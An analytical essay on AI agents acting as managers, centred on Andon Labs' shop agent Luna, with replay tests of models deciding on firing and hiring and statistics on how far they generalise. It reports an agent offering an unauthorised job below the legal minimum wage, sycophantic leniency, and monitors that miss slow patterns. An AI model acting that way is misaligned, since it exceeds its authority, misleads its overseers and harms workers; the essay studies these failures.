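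Before 2026, Andon Labs' agents ran vending machines and had no staff. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and companies in related fields. The agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs a fee for physical work such as restocking. In one of these projects, Project Vend, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices.

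In December 2025, Anthropic published a report on the project's second phase. When an employee told Claudius about shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job guarding the shop at a wage below California's legal minimum, though nobody had authorized it to hire a guard. This was a playful office experiment, and no one worked for that wage. Claudius was generally accommodating and gave discounts and free goods to people who asked for them. An agent that is eager to please can still propose illegal pay, probably because it never looks up the law.

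Anthropic reports that Claudius's weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the same phase, while the project expanded from San Francisco to New York and London. The Next Web notes that Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Better business results are therefore weak evidence that an agent has become a better employer.

### The missing comparison

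Most of the record above comes from messages that the agents sent or received. These logs are good evidence of what an agent wrote and are hard to embellish afterwards. They don't cover what happened only in person, such as the offline conversations with the dismissed worker, or a barista quietly swapping shifts because Mona had forgotten his holiday. Andon Labs also reports its totals without the number of shifts worked, so nobody outside the company can turn 27 late arrivals into a rate. That count would suggest a breakdown in discipline if staff had worked a hundred shifts, but better punctuality than many shops manage if they had worked a thousand.

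Visits by outsiders fill some of these gaps. John Torous and Jill Noorily, two members of a hospital's psychiatry division, tried to buy something at Andon Market in June. The Next Web reports that Luna was offline and the employee on duty couldn't take cash, card or electronic payment because no one had authorised it. A log of Luna's decisions would hardly show this, since Luna made none that day. The staffing failure is instructive because a human manager who expected to be away would normally leave someone in charge.

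However, a visit covers only a few hours. A reporter from the local news site SFGate found the shop without customers in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Staff may well find their manager relaxed when they have nobody to serve, but the same manager might be much harder to work for in a busy shop, where customers have to queue if a colleague is missing.

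The employees know more than any visitor, but there are only a handful of them. Rivera called Luna "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had", which agrees with the logs. She also doubted that an AI boss could work without humans, which fits what is known about the division of labour. Petersson describes a business with zero human "decision-makers", in the words of Fortune (2026), but BZH Life reports that Andon Labs' team handles personnel matters and that people sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift, so some of what the staff experience as Luna's management is this team's work.

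The largest gap is that nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager. New shops have chaotic first weeks, inexperienced managers lose rotas, and plenty of human bosses text their staff at night. Without a comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the trouble at Andon Market is due to Luna and how much to opening a shop with a new team. The most useful comparison would need a human manager with the same budget, handbook and pay scale. Andon Labs could then compare how long each manager took to issue a first warning, how much of their approved leave staff got, and whether staff became more punctual. The last result matters a lot, since staff may have been late more often because Luna never objected.

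The café's change of model is the closest thing to an experiment so far. Ynet reports that Mona spent about $38,000 against $9,000 in revenue while running on Gemini, and began cutting its orders after the switch to GPT-5.5. But the café was also several months older by then, which may explain some of the change. The reported change is in spending, and nobody has published counts of night messages or forgotten holidays from before and after the switch.

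### Software that never loses count

Rule-based tracking doesn't have Luna's memory problem. Amazon's American warehouses are the best-documented example because Lecher (2019) published company documents about them in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for "productivity"*. Workers scanned items as they handled them. The system calculated each worker's rate from the scans and recorded the gaps between them, which Amazon called "time off task". If the rate was too low or the gaps too long, the system generated a warning, and further failures could lead to dismissal.

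In a letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints about unfair treatment by employers, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system produced warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for low productivity at a warehouse in Baltimore, about 12% of the warehouse's 2,500 or so full-time staff.

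Amazon's lawyer described the dismissal process as automatic when answering a former worker's claim that Amazon had dismissed him in retaliation for protected activity. An automatic process is a good defence against the charge that a supervisor held a grudge. When journalists asked about the same process, Amazon stressed that supervisors could override it. Both statements can be true, since supervisors may have the power to cancel a warning but rarely use it. The published documents don't show how often supervisors did so, which leaves unclear how much human judgement the process involved. The documents also describe an old version of the system. In June 2021, Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period, which should make a single bad hour less important.

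A gap between scans can have many causes, including a broken scanner, a trip to a distant toilet, an injury, or a chat with a colleague. The system measures the gap accurately, but someone else has to supply the reason. Luna, by contrast, read the reasons but kept no count.

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms can remove a worker by closing the account, which they call deactivation. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty had been deactivated, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those forty of wrongdoing. A similar rate among deactivated workers elsewhere would be a terrible record, but the sample was small and not random, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. Human Rights Watch also campaigns for stronger protection of these workers. The survey is still good evidence that wrongful deactivation is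 common enough to appear repeatedly in a small group, and each case could mean days or weeks without income.

The most extreme failures occur when nobody can stop the process. The Conversation describes the case of a man named Diallo, whose previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Automated systems then processed his dismissal, which his current managers could neither explain nor overrule. The article argues that artificial intelligence could have saved him, because the software had no model of why a company dismisses people and so couldn't detect that nothing about his case fitted. A language model probably would notice that a valued employee with supportive managers was an odd candidate for dismissal, but given Luna's record, it is less certain that it would act without a prompt.

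Trackers are not always harsher, as Target's points system shows. Target gives a quarter of a point for each late arrival past an eight-minute limit, and 12 points end a job. If all 17 of the late arrivals at Andon Market had passed that limit, the worker would have had 4.25 points, so points alone would not have ended the job. The twelfth late arrival would have brought the total to three points and led to a check-in with a supervisor, and the worker would have known how close they were to dismissal. On this record, the tracker's main advantage over Luna is that it acts at a predictable time, which a company can combine with a lenient threshold.

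### How many employers use such software

Surveys of algorithmic management give very different totals, mostly because they count different things. The most useful starting point is an OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). It covered software that fully or partly automates managers' traditional tasks of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

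Under this broad definition, a firm counts if it uses even one tool, whether that tool suggests shifts or scores every phone call. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many American workers have software making important decisions about them. The answers on trust are more informative, because the managers who gave them use the tools and have some reason to defend them. Nearly two thirds of managers had at least one concern. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was that it was unclear who would be accountable if the software made a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't easily follow its logic.

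*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) surveyed about 70,000 workers across the European Union. A little over a third reported digital monitoring of their working hours. The OECD's figure for European firms is much higher, but the two are compatible because a firm may use a tool on only one team. Workers may also be unaware of software their managers use, so the true share could be higher.

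Neither survey covers managers who privately ask a chatbot what to do about an employee. Resume Builder (2025) polled 1,342 American managers about this in *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. Six in ten said they used AI to make decisions about the people who report to them. Of those who did, 64% used it in decisions about dismissals, or nearly two in five of everyone polled. More than a fifth of the users said they often let AI make the final decision without human input.

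| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Main result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers at over 6,000 firms in six countries | At least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers | 90% of firms in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan | An intergovernmental organisation |
| Joint Research Centre | About 70,000 workers in the EU | Digital monitoring of the respondent's own working hours | A little over a third of workers | The European Commission's research service |
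| Resume Builder | 1,342 managers in the US | Using AI to make decisions about direct reports | Six in ten managers | A company that sells help with CVs |

The Resume Builder figures deserve the least weight. The company earns money from people worried about their jobs, and alarming numbers bring it free publicity. The survey's wording is also ambiguous. A manager who asked a chatbot to polish a dismissal letter and one who asked it whom to dismiss could both say they had used AI to make the decision. But even if the true share were only a quarter of the poll's figure, about one in ten American managers would still have used AI in a dismissal decision, and many of them may work for firms with no rules on doing so. Fortune (2025) reports that many companies talk about how they want employees to use language models, but far fewer have written coherent guidelines or trained anyone to follow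 them.

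## Tests of how AI models decide on firing and hiring

A manager who asks a chatbot whether to dismiss someone usually asks only once, but the same model might answer differently on a second try because it normally draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. Replays, which rerun a recorded situation with the same or another model, estimate how often a model reaches each answer. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal at Andon Market and the later search for a replacement.

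### Reruns of the dismissal

Andon Labs ran the dismissal scenario three times on each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four recommended dismissal in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs hasn't explained why. TechFeed doesn't give counts for the other two models. If each of them recommended dismissal once or twice, then dismissal was recommended in 14 to 16 of the 21 runs.

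Like TechFeed's other figures, these counts are second-hand and may contain copying errors. News Anyway confirms that Andon Labs used seven models but gives no results.

Andon Labs later tested an eighth model, OpenAI's much older GPT-4o, because an X user had predicted that it wouldn't dismiss the worker. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs, so the prediction was mostly right, and it deserves more credit than an explanation offered after the result was known. TechFeed doesn't report the number of runs, but it can't have been three, because three runs can't produce a rate of 20%.

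The dismissal was a single event, but the replays make it unlikely that Luna's recommendation was a fluke that other models would never repeat. Still, all 21 replays involved the same worker, whose record was very bad, so they don't show what the models would do with a worker who was late for five shifts out of 23.

The other models also started from Luna's history with this worker. A stricter model in charge of the shop might have issued a warning by the ninth shift, and then the situation in the replay would never have arisen. The replay therefore tests how each model handles a problem that a previous manager neglected, not how it would have run the shop itself. This is still useful because companies do replace the model behind an agent.

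The dismissal rate also doesn't measure how well the models decided, because dismissal wasn't clearly the right answer. Luna itself offered a final written warning as an alternative. If Terra recommended that in all three runs, many employment advisers would prefer its answer. If it recommended another friendly chat, it repeated Luna's mistake. A count of dismissals doesn't distinguish between a final warning and another chat.

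### How much three runs can establish

Suppose a model recommends dismissal with a fixed probability *p* in each run. The chance of three dismissals in three runs is then *p*³. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes the values of *p* that would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*³ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.29, so three dismissals in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. Terra never recommended dismissal in three runs, so its upper limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.71. Its true rate could therefore be as high as 71%.

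| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Dismissal in 3 of 3 runs (four models) | 29% to 100% |
| Dismissal in 0 of 3 runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0% to 71% |
| Dismissal in 20% of runs (GPT-4o), if there were 5 runs | 0.5% to 72% |
| The same, if there were 20 runs | 6% to 44% |
| The same, if there were 100 runs | 13% to 29% |

The first two intervals overlap between 29% and 71%. A model that decided by tossing a coin would produce three dismissals in three runs one time in eight, and none equally often. Comparing Terra directly with one of the four consistent models isn't conclusive either. If both had the same dismissal rate and three of their six runs ended in dismissal, all three dismissals would come from the same model in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time.

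The seven models together give better evidence that models differ. If they all had the same dismissal rate, results this uneven would occur between about 1% and 5% of the time, according to an exact test that holds the total number of dismissals fixed. The range depends on how the two unreported models split. The choice of model therefore probably affects whether a worker in this position keeps the job, but the experiment is too small to show by how much or to rank the models reliably.

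Treating the runs as a sample of 21 doesn't solve this. Three runs of one model resemble each other much more than runs of three different models do, so the second and third runs add less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per model and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same model. The result ranges from 21 when *ρ* = 0 to seven when *ρ* = 1. For the dismissal results, *ρ* is between about 0.5 and 0.6, which makes the 21 runs equivalent to about ten independent ones. Even that may be too high, because models from the same company share much of their training.

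This correction accounts only for the similarity between runs of the same model. All the runs also use the same worker, handbook and messages from a staff member, so they provide only one case for estimating how often AI models recommend dismissing workers who are frequently late. Testing seven models once on each of three different workers would have cost about the same and been more informative.

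### Do more capable models dismiss more readily?

TechFeed reports that the more capable models tended to choose dismissal more consistently. If this trend is real, a worker's job could become less secure with each model upgrade, since companies generally replace their models with more capable ones.

Seven models are very few for detecting a trend. If capability had nothing to do with dismissal, there would be a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, that the four models that always dismissed were also the four most capable. An exact match would therefore be decent evidence. But if one of the four were out of place, the chance of a match at least that close would be 13 in 35, or 37%, and the pattern would mean very little. The claim therefore depends on the exact capability ranking of the models, which changes with the benchmark.

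Terra is hard to reconcile with the claim. OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Luna, Terra and Sol, which Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* describes as roughly "good", "better" and "best". (The shop's agent is also called Luna but runs on Anthropic's Claude.) OpenAI says Sol beat Claude Fable on some benchmarks. The trend holds without exception only if Terra is the least capable of the seven models, which is possible if the other six were all their makers' best.

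GPT-4o, an old model, seldom recommended dismissal, but this is weaker evidence for the trend than it first seems, because the far more capable Terra recommended dismissal no more often. A model with a true rate of 20% would produce no dismissals in three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The two models may therefore behave identically in this case despite being generations apart, which suggests that something other than capability explains at least part of the variation.

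One possible explanation is how a company trains its models to treat people. GPT-4o's low dismissal rate seems better explained by a general tendency to avoid harsh recommendations than by sycophancy, meaning being too ready to agree with users. TechFeed notes that critics had called GPT-4o sycophantic and that the low rate fits this reputation, although the test can't show that one caused the other. But in the dismissal exchange, the agent was answering a member of Andon Labs' staff, who had hinted that the worker should go, so a sycophantic model would have recommended dismissal more often than the others. Sycophancy would explain GPT-4o's result only if it was directed at the worker, who wasn't part of that conversation.

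The same ambiguity affects the models that always recommended dismissal. A more capable model may be better at connecting a list of late arrivals to a written rule, and it may also be better at inferring which answer its employer wants. Either ability would lead it to recommend dismissal here, but only the first is a reason to trust the recommendation.

In the shop itself, Luna was already running on a newer model when it logged the 91-minute delay as "no issue". This doesn't directly contradict the replays, since one late arrival doesn't call for dismissal, but it suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily a stricter manager from day to day, even if it is quicker to recommend dismissal when asked. According to Profile, Petersson doesn't rule out agents making better management decisions as developers train them on specialised data. If that happens, the training may matter more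 than general capability, and results from current models will be of little use for predicting how later ones decide.

### What the staff's prompts contribute

Before Luna recommended dismissal, a person had sent it to look for the handbook, told it about formal conversations and asked whether the worker was "really the right fit". A replay that includes these prompts starts after someone else has noticed the problem, judged it serious and brought it to the model. It can measure what the model recommends at that point, but not whether the model would have raised the matter itself, which Luna failed to do.

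Neither Terra's three refusals nor the other models' twelve or more dismissals show how a model would handle repeated lateness while managing a real shop. A model could recommend dismissal in every replay and still answer "no problem at all" to every late worker for months. To test for that, Andon Labs would have to start the replay much earlier, with the worker's message on the morning of the third late arrival, and leave the handbook in storage for the model to find. It would then count the further shifts before the model issued a warning or told anyone about the problem. Such a replay would be harder to build because the worker's later behaviour might depend on what the model wrote, and a recording can't change in response.

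Because the prompts mix evidence with pressure, a replay that includes all of them can't show which of the two influenced a model's recommendation. Running the prompts separately would help, but reversing the pressure would reveal more. The tester would keep the record and the news of the conversations the same, but ask the model to consider whether the shop had been too hard on this worker. A model that relies on the evidence should give nearly the same recommendation either way. If the recommendation switches between dismissal and another chance depending on the question, it mainly reflects the opinion of the person asking.

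Three runs of each version wouldn't be enough. If the wording moved the dismissal rate from 50% to 80%, a tester would need about 40 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is a modest number for a computer test, especially given what it costs to run a shop for five months.

A company could use the same test before relying on an agent's recommendations, since a manager who wants to get rid of someone will rarely phrase the question neutrally. But the agent should still change its recommendation when the facts change. Luna's file was missing the formal conversations, so an agent that ignored a correction because it came from the boss would have judged the worker on an incomplete record. Preferably, the agent would also ask when the conversations took place and what the worker was told.

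### The search for a replacement

After the dismissal, Luna considered a new applicant whose file raised several concerns. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs replayed this decision too, and the models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs. They treated the applicant's frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. They can be, but an employer who had just dismissed a worker for unreliability might have asked why the applicant kept leaving.

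| Point in the process | What the model now had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | The application, with its warning signs | 21 of 21 runs favoured hiring |
| Reminder | Andon Labs' account of the dismissed worker's problems | 18 of 21 wanted to check references before hiring |
| After the checks | No referee had been reached, but the applicant had worked a paid trial shift | 17 of 21 favoured hiring |
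| New rule from Andon Labs | At least one confirmed reference required | The shop rejected the applicant |

The first result was unanimous across 21 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate would be at least 84%, again using an exact 95% interval. If runs of the same model always agreed, they would count as only seven results, and the lower limit would fall to 59%. So most models of this kind would probably recommend hiring this applicant. How they would treat other doubtful applicants is much less certain, because Andon Labs tested only one.

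The reminder contained no new facts about the applicant, but it gave the models a reason to be more careful, since one of the three people Luna had hired had turned out badly. Asking for references was a sensible response, so the 18 changed answers shouldn't be dismissed as mere obedience. But the models evidently already had the knowledge that employers check references, and didn't use it until a person reminded them of the earlier worker.

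Most models asked for references but, more worryingly, most then recommended hiring without any. If the same 21 runs continued from one stage to the next, at least 14 of them must have done both (18 + 17 − 21 = 14). If Andon Labs instead started each stage afresh from Luna's own history, the same run didn't necessarily do both.

Those 17 runs can reasonably be defended, because the applicant had worked a trial shift in the meantime, and a good shift is some evidence of how someone will work. However, a trial shift is a poor test of the problem that had worried Andon Labs, because someone can be punctual and pleasant on the day a job depends on it and still be late for most of the following month.

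The failure to reach any referees was also evidence about the applicant, and a careful manager would have taken it into account. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer can't reach the referees of 20% of good applicants and 50% of bad ones. An employer who was 70% confident in an applicant should then be only about 48% confident after nobody answers. The effect would be smaller if the referees ignored the messages because they came from an AI. The silence would then be due more to Luna being an AI than to the applicant's quality, and the obvious next step would be to have a person phone the referees.

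Andon Labs settled the matter by requiring at least one confirmed reference. The rule was easy to apply because a reference is either confirmed or not, so the model no longer had to weigh a missing reference against a pleasant trial shift. But Andon Labs introduced the rule after Luna had already failed to reach the referees, so it was close to a decision not to hire this applicant. The episode is better evidence that people can stop an agent from hiring than that the agent would apply such a rule properly to many applicants.

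Nobody knows whether the applicant would have been late, because they never worked at the shop beyond the trial. It is therefore unclear whether the rejection was right or the 21 recommendations were errors. The shop was also short of staff, and an owner who has to close whenever one of the two remaining employees is ill might well take a chance on a doubtful applicant. Andon Labs didn't give human managers the same file to see how many would.

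### Quick to hire?

Andon Labs titled its blog post "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", News Anyway reports. The replays support the claim about quick hiring for one applicant. But Luna had been more selective in the spring, when it held about 20 interviews and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It had hired only three people by the time of the dismissal.

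The difference may be due to how the choice was presented. A manager with 20 applicants for a few jobs has to reject most of them, whatever it thinks of them. Hiring is the easier choice when there is one applicant for a vacancy, because rejecting that person means finding a reason and restarting the search. Retail experience was also a much simpler criterion to apply than the later warning signs, since the manager only had to look for it on a CV. If the presentation explains the difference, the same model would be more careful when given several applicants to compare. Andon Labs could test this by replaying the same file alongside two or three ordinary ones.

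The two habits could also come from the models' tendency to go along with whatever they are asked, rather than from the soft-hearted temperament the title implies. The models excuse a late worker who asks for understanding and recommend an applicant who asks for a job, and most of them recommend dismissal when a staff member hints at it. If compliance is the cause, an agent would be lenient only as long as the people writing to it want lenience. Terra's refusal to recommend dismissal and GPT-4o's mostly lenient answers don't fit this account, so it can't be the whole explanation. The reversed question would help to separate the two explanations, because a soft-hearted model would resist the push towards dismissal, while a compliant one would follow both pushes.

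### Whether the applicant's identity matters

A model can recommend hiring at a sensible rate overall and still treat one group of applicants worse than another. The replays can't detect this, because each used the same person throughout. The standard test compares the model's answers to two versions of an application that differ only in a detail such as the name, which can suggest the applicant's sex or ethnic background. A consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

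The replacement file would be a bad choice for such a test. All 21 runs favoured hiring, so changing the name could hardly have raised the rate, and the test would have missed a preference for another group. Testers need applications that the model approves about half the time. The dismissal case may work better for the models that gave mixed answers, and it would show whether the same 17 late arrivals count more against some workers than others.

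Small differences also take many runs to detect. A test needs about 290 applications in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70% in the rate of favourable answers. A shop that hires three people a year would never find such a gap from its own records, and neither would the applicants. An employer that used the same agent for thousands of applications would have enough data within months, but it would already have rejected people by then.

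A model that treats names equally can still disadvantage some groups. Luna's preference for retail experience didn't depend on applicants' identities, but it ruled out at least some students, who are mostly young. The requirement is ordinary for a shop, and a human manager might have used it too. Detecting its effect would require comparing the people Luna rejected with everyone who applied, in addition to swapping names on a CV.

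## Why the lateness went unaddressed: memory, monitoring and initiative

Every replay of the dismissal began after a person had noticed the lateness and raised it with the model, so the replays can't explain why Luna let it go on for so long. According to IBTimes UK, Andon Labs counts poor memory among the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, because information sometimes drops out of its working context. Poor memory is probably part of the explanation, but the lost handbook is unlikely to be all of it, because a manager doesn't need a handbook to see that 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts are a problem.

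### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the handbook, which contained the attendance rule, had left Luna's context window. It was still in Luna's stored memory, but nothing made Luna search for it. If this was the only problem, Andon Labs could have fixed it by putting the rule in Luna's standing instructions.

Even with the rule in view, Luna would have had trouble applying it because its records of lateness were incomplete. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six late arrivals and passed over eleven. A complete list of clock-ins would fix this.

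Luna may also have had the rule and some records of lateness but never added the records up. Scottish Legal News reports that the model did not identify the pattern on its own. A worker's message usually concerns one morning, and Luna could answer it sensibly without considering any other. On this explanation, Luna lacked a running total, such as a line above each message giving the number of times the worker had arrived late in the past 30 days.

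Alternatively, Luna may have seen the pattern but been too accommodating to act on it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) calls all of the company's vending-machine agents "very sycophantic" and attributes this to developers training models to be helpful chatbots, although running a business requires different behavior. Better records wouldn't help such an agent, because it could read the total and still write "no problem at all".

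| Explanation | Evidence for it | Why it probably isn't the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rule | Luna proposed a warning once it had found the handbook | The lateness was obviously excessive under any rule |
| Missing records | Luna left eleven late arrivals unrecorded | The six recorded ones were already twice the threshold |
| No running total | Luna didn't raise the pattern until Andon Labs did | Luna also gave way on matters that needed no total |
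| Accommodation | Luna answered lateness with reassurance | Luna recommended dismissal when a person pressed the point |

The best evidence for accommodation is that Luna approved days off that closed the shop, which The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* also reports. Luna needed only the request and that day's rota to see the problem, so a poor memory for past events doesn't explain the approvals well. Luna may not have opened the rota, but approving an absence without checking whether anyone else could work is also a kind of accommodation.

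Luna's sharp order to the worker who left the shop unattended seems to show that it could be strict when a single message contained the whole problem. This would make the missing total a better explanation for the unaddressed lateness than accommodation. By then, however, Luna knew that Andon Labs had already approved the worker's dismissal, and it might have been much gentler with a worker in good standing. Even this reply included an offer of help, which Mint quotes as "tell me what you needed and I'll handle it remotely".

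The explanations also overlap. Ynetnews reasonably attributes Luna's tolerance partly to the missing handbook, but an agent inclined to please people also has less reason to look for a rule that would make the conversation unpleasant. The same inclination may explain a missing record, if Luna wrote nothing down because it had just told the worker that nothing was wrong.

A replay starting on the morning of the third late arrival could separate the causes. The tester would vary whether the rule was in the context window or only in storage, whether the attendance record was complete, and whether the message came with a total. That makes eight versions, or 320 runs at 40 runs each. If the model still sent a friendly reply when it had the rule, the full record and the total in its context window, the remaining cause would be accommodation. The tester could confirm this by asking the same model,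 outside its role as manager, what the handbook provides for a third unexcused late arrival. If the model correctly answers "a written warning" but doesn't consider one when it writes to the worker, the problem isn't memory.

### When the manager excuses everything

Even a perfect memory wouldn't have been enough under Luna's handbook, because the late arrivals that Luna excused didn't count towards the threshold.

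In its reply about the 10:45 arrival, Luna wrote that "the store will simply open when you arrive", according to Mint. This moved the shop's opening time to suit the worker. To count the extra 23 minutes as lateness, Luna would have had to compare the clock-in time with its own earlier message and decide that the excuse no longer applied.

This feature of the rule makes the handbook a poor safeguard against a lenient manager. Employers normally set a threshold so that the response to repeated lateness doesn't depend on the manager's mood, but here the count itself depended on that mood. The feature also makes "Luna forgot its own rule" a less serious criticism than it sounds, because a manager who remembered the rule perfectly could have excused everyone and issued no warnings without breaking it.

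### How an agent loses a rule or a count

In the loop that Zhao and colleagues describe, a rule or a count can be lost when the software loads the starting context, when it updates that context after a step, or when a task ends and the agent has saved nothing for the next one.

Suppose that Luna has just written the handbook. The full text is in its context window, so it would answer any question about lateness correctly. Over the following days, the window fills with supplier emails, camera images and customer orders. The software then has to make room, usually by deleting the oldest text or having a model replace it with a summary. A summary of the first week might read "wrote employee handbook, hired staff, opened shop", which is accurate but omits the attendance rule.

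Summaries are hard to get right because the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. When Luna wrote the handbook, nobody had been late yet. Repeated summaries lose more detail, since each one covers the previous summary as well as the newer text. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarizing, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten (0.9¹⁰).

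Summarising damages a count more than a rule. A summariser may turn three messages about three late mornings into "some minor lateness, all resolved", which removes both the number and the dates. A note that says "late twice" isn't enough either, because Luna's handbook used a rolling 30-day period and the agent needs the dates to know when to drop each late arrival. For each new late arrival, the agent also has to find the existing list, add the date and save the result. If it starts a new note instead, a later search may return two conflicting lists.

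Notes keep information from being lost when an agent's context is summarised, because they are stored outside the context window. Andon Labs gave its vending-machine agents a note-taking system, including notes that it told them were private, although staff monitored these too. An agent can write too many notes as well as too few, and a search can then return a useless note in place of the useful one. Because nobody had answered it for a while, one of the agents became convinced that it faced a payment crisis and filled its system with practically meaningless notes and tasks.

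To retrieve a note, an agent has to search for it. Many agents convert each stored passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, do the same with the search phrase, and return the few passages whose numbers are closest. This works well for finding a handbook but badly for counting, because a search that returns five passages can't show 17 late arrivals. Five would be enough to show that the worker had passed a threshold of three, but only if they concerned the same worker and month. An ordinary table of clock-ins is far more reliable for counting.

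Luna found the handbook as soon as a person asked for a "deep memory search", as The Star quotes the instruction, so the handbook was still in storage and the search worked. Before that, Luna had repeatedly let the same worker arrive late without looking up the rule. Andon Labs makes a similar distinction about its older agents, which gave customers false information either because the correct facts no longer fitted in the context window or because the agents forgot to use a tool to check. A larger window helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

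### What the monitors could see

Andon Labs also uses software to monitor its agents, but this software has limited memory too. According to Andon Labs, its vending machines had oversight agents that looked for obvious misbehaviour in real time. To save money, the company showed each oversight agent only a short stretch of messages. The stretches overlapped to avoid splitting important exchanges, but a pattern spread over 23 shifts is much longer than any overlap, and each friendly reply to a late worker looks harmless on its own.

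From time to time, the company also exported longer parts of the history and had a reasoning model check them for misbehaviour by the agent, such as lying or harmful content. Each part was as long as the model's context window allowed, so it could well include several late arrivals. However, kindness to a worker is not an obvious example of misbehaviour.

News Anyway describes a guardrail at the shop that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt, the standing instructions from Andon Labs, and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Luna wrote the attendance rule itself, in a separate handbook. Unless someone copied that rule into the system prompt, the guardrail could not check Luna's replies against it, and lacked the rule at the same time as Luna did.

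### Why remembering to act is harder

Psychologists call remembering past events retrospective memory, and remembering to do something at the right moment prospective memory. A person can have good retrospective memory but poor prospective memory, such as someone who forgets to stop at the shop but can recite the shopping list at home. An AI agent has the same difficulty for more mechanical reasons.

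A question about the past gives the agent both a reason to search and the terms to search for. If the owner asks how often a worker has been late this month, the agent can search for the worker's name, "late" and "month", and it can't answer without searching. If it gets the number wrong, the owner may check and correct it.

When a worker is late for the third time, nobody asks the agent about the lateness rule or the earlier cases. The worker sends a message about a delayed bus, and a polite reply completes the task. To act on the rule, the agent has to recognise the message as a case of lateness under the handbook, search for both the rule and the earlier cases, compare the total with the threshold, and then do something the worker didn't request and won't like. Skipping any of these steps produces no error message, and the resulting reply would be fine for a worker who had never been late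 before.

An agent could check every rule against every message, but with 40 rules and 100 messages a day, that would take 4,000 checks, nearly all of which would find nothing. Developers therefore rely on the model to identify which rule matters. This works better for a rule about leaving the shop unattended, where the message itself describes the violation, than for a rule about repeated lateness, where the third message looks exactly like the first.

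One of Andon Labs' vending-machine agents provides a close parallel. It announced a "Happy Hour" in which customers could buy anything for a dollar, and accepted one order after another, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck. Andon Labs reports that the agent calculated the totals only after somebody asked whether the offer was financially viable. It found costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40, sent the company an urgent alert asking for guidance, and eventually cancelled the orders. The agent was able to do the calculation and understand the result, but hadn't done it while it was handling customers' requests.

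Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible effectively countered the influence of customers' requests. The company also sent its agents a scheduled daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. A similar reminder might have led the agent to notice the lateness if it had mentioned attendance. A general request to reflect leaves the agent to decide what deserves attention, and judging by its log, it would not have chosen a morning it had marked "no issue".

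### How long should it have taken?

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each failure contributed to the detection delay. Suppose the worker has the same chance *p* of being late on every shift, independently of other shifts, and the 30-day limit doesn't matter. On average, the third late arrival then comes at shift 3/*p*.

With 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, *p* is 17/23, or about 0.74. The third late arrival comes at shift 4.1 on average, and has a 72% chance of coming by the fourth shift. A manager who saw every late arrival and kept count could therefore usually have considered a written warning within the worker's first week or two.

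If Luna recorded only six late arrivals in the same 23 shifts, the chance of a recorded late arrival is 6/23 per shift, or about 0.26, and the third one comes at shift 11.5 on average. Incomplete records therefore delay the third recorded late arrival by a little over seven shifts, which is a week and a half for someone working five shifts a week and nearly four weeks for someone working two. That delay is serious, but on these assumptions there is a 96% chance that the third late arrival is recorded within the 23 shifts. Someone who regularly checked even these incomplete records would very probably have found the problem while the worker was still there.

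If Luna excuses a share *e* of all late arrivals, the third unexcused one comes on average at shift 3/(*p*(1 − *e*)).

| What counts towards the rule | Chance per shift | Average shift of the third |
|---|---|---|
| Every late arrival | 0.74 | 4.1 |
| Half of them, because Luna excuses the rest | 0.37 | 8.1 |
| Only the recorded ones (six in 23 shifts) | 0.26 | 11.5 |
| One in ten, because Luna excuses the rest | 0.07 | 40.6 |
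| None, because Luna excuses them all | 0 | Never |

Luna still has to check the count. If it checks with probability *c* on each shift, starting with the shift on which the third record appears, the average further delay is 1/*c* − 1 shifts. Checking on half the shifts adds one shift on average, and checking on one in ten adds nine, which is more than the delay from incomplete records. If *c* is zero, the delay is unlimited, whether Luna recorded six late arrivals or all 17. The published account fits this last case best, because no action followed from the count until a person from Andon Labs intervened.

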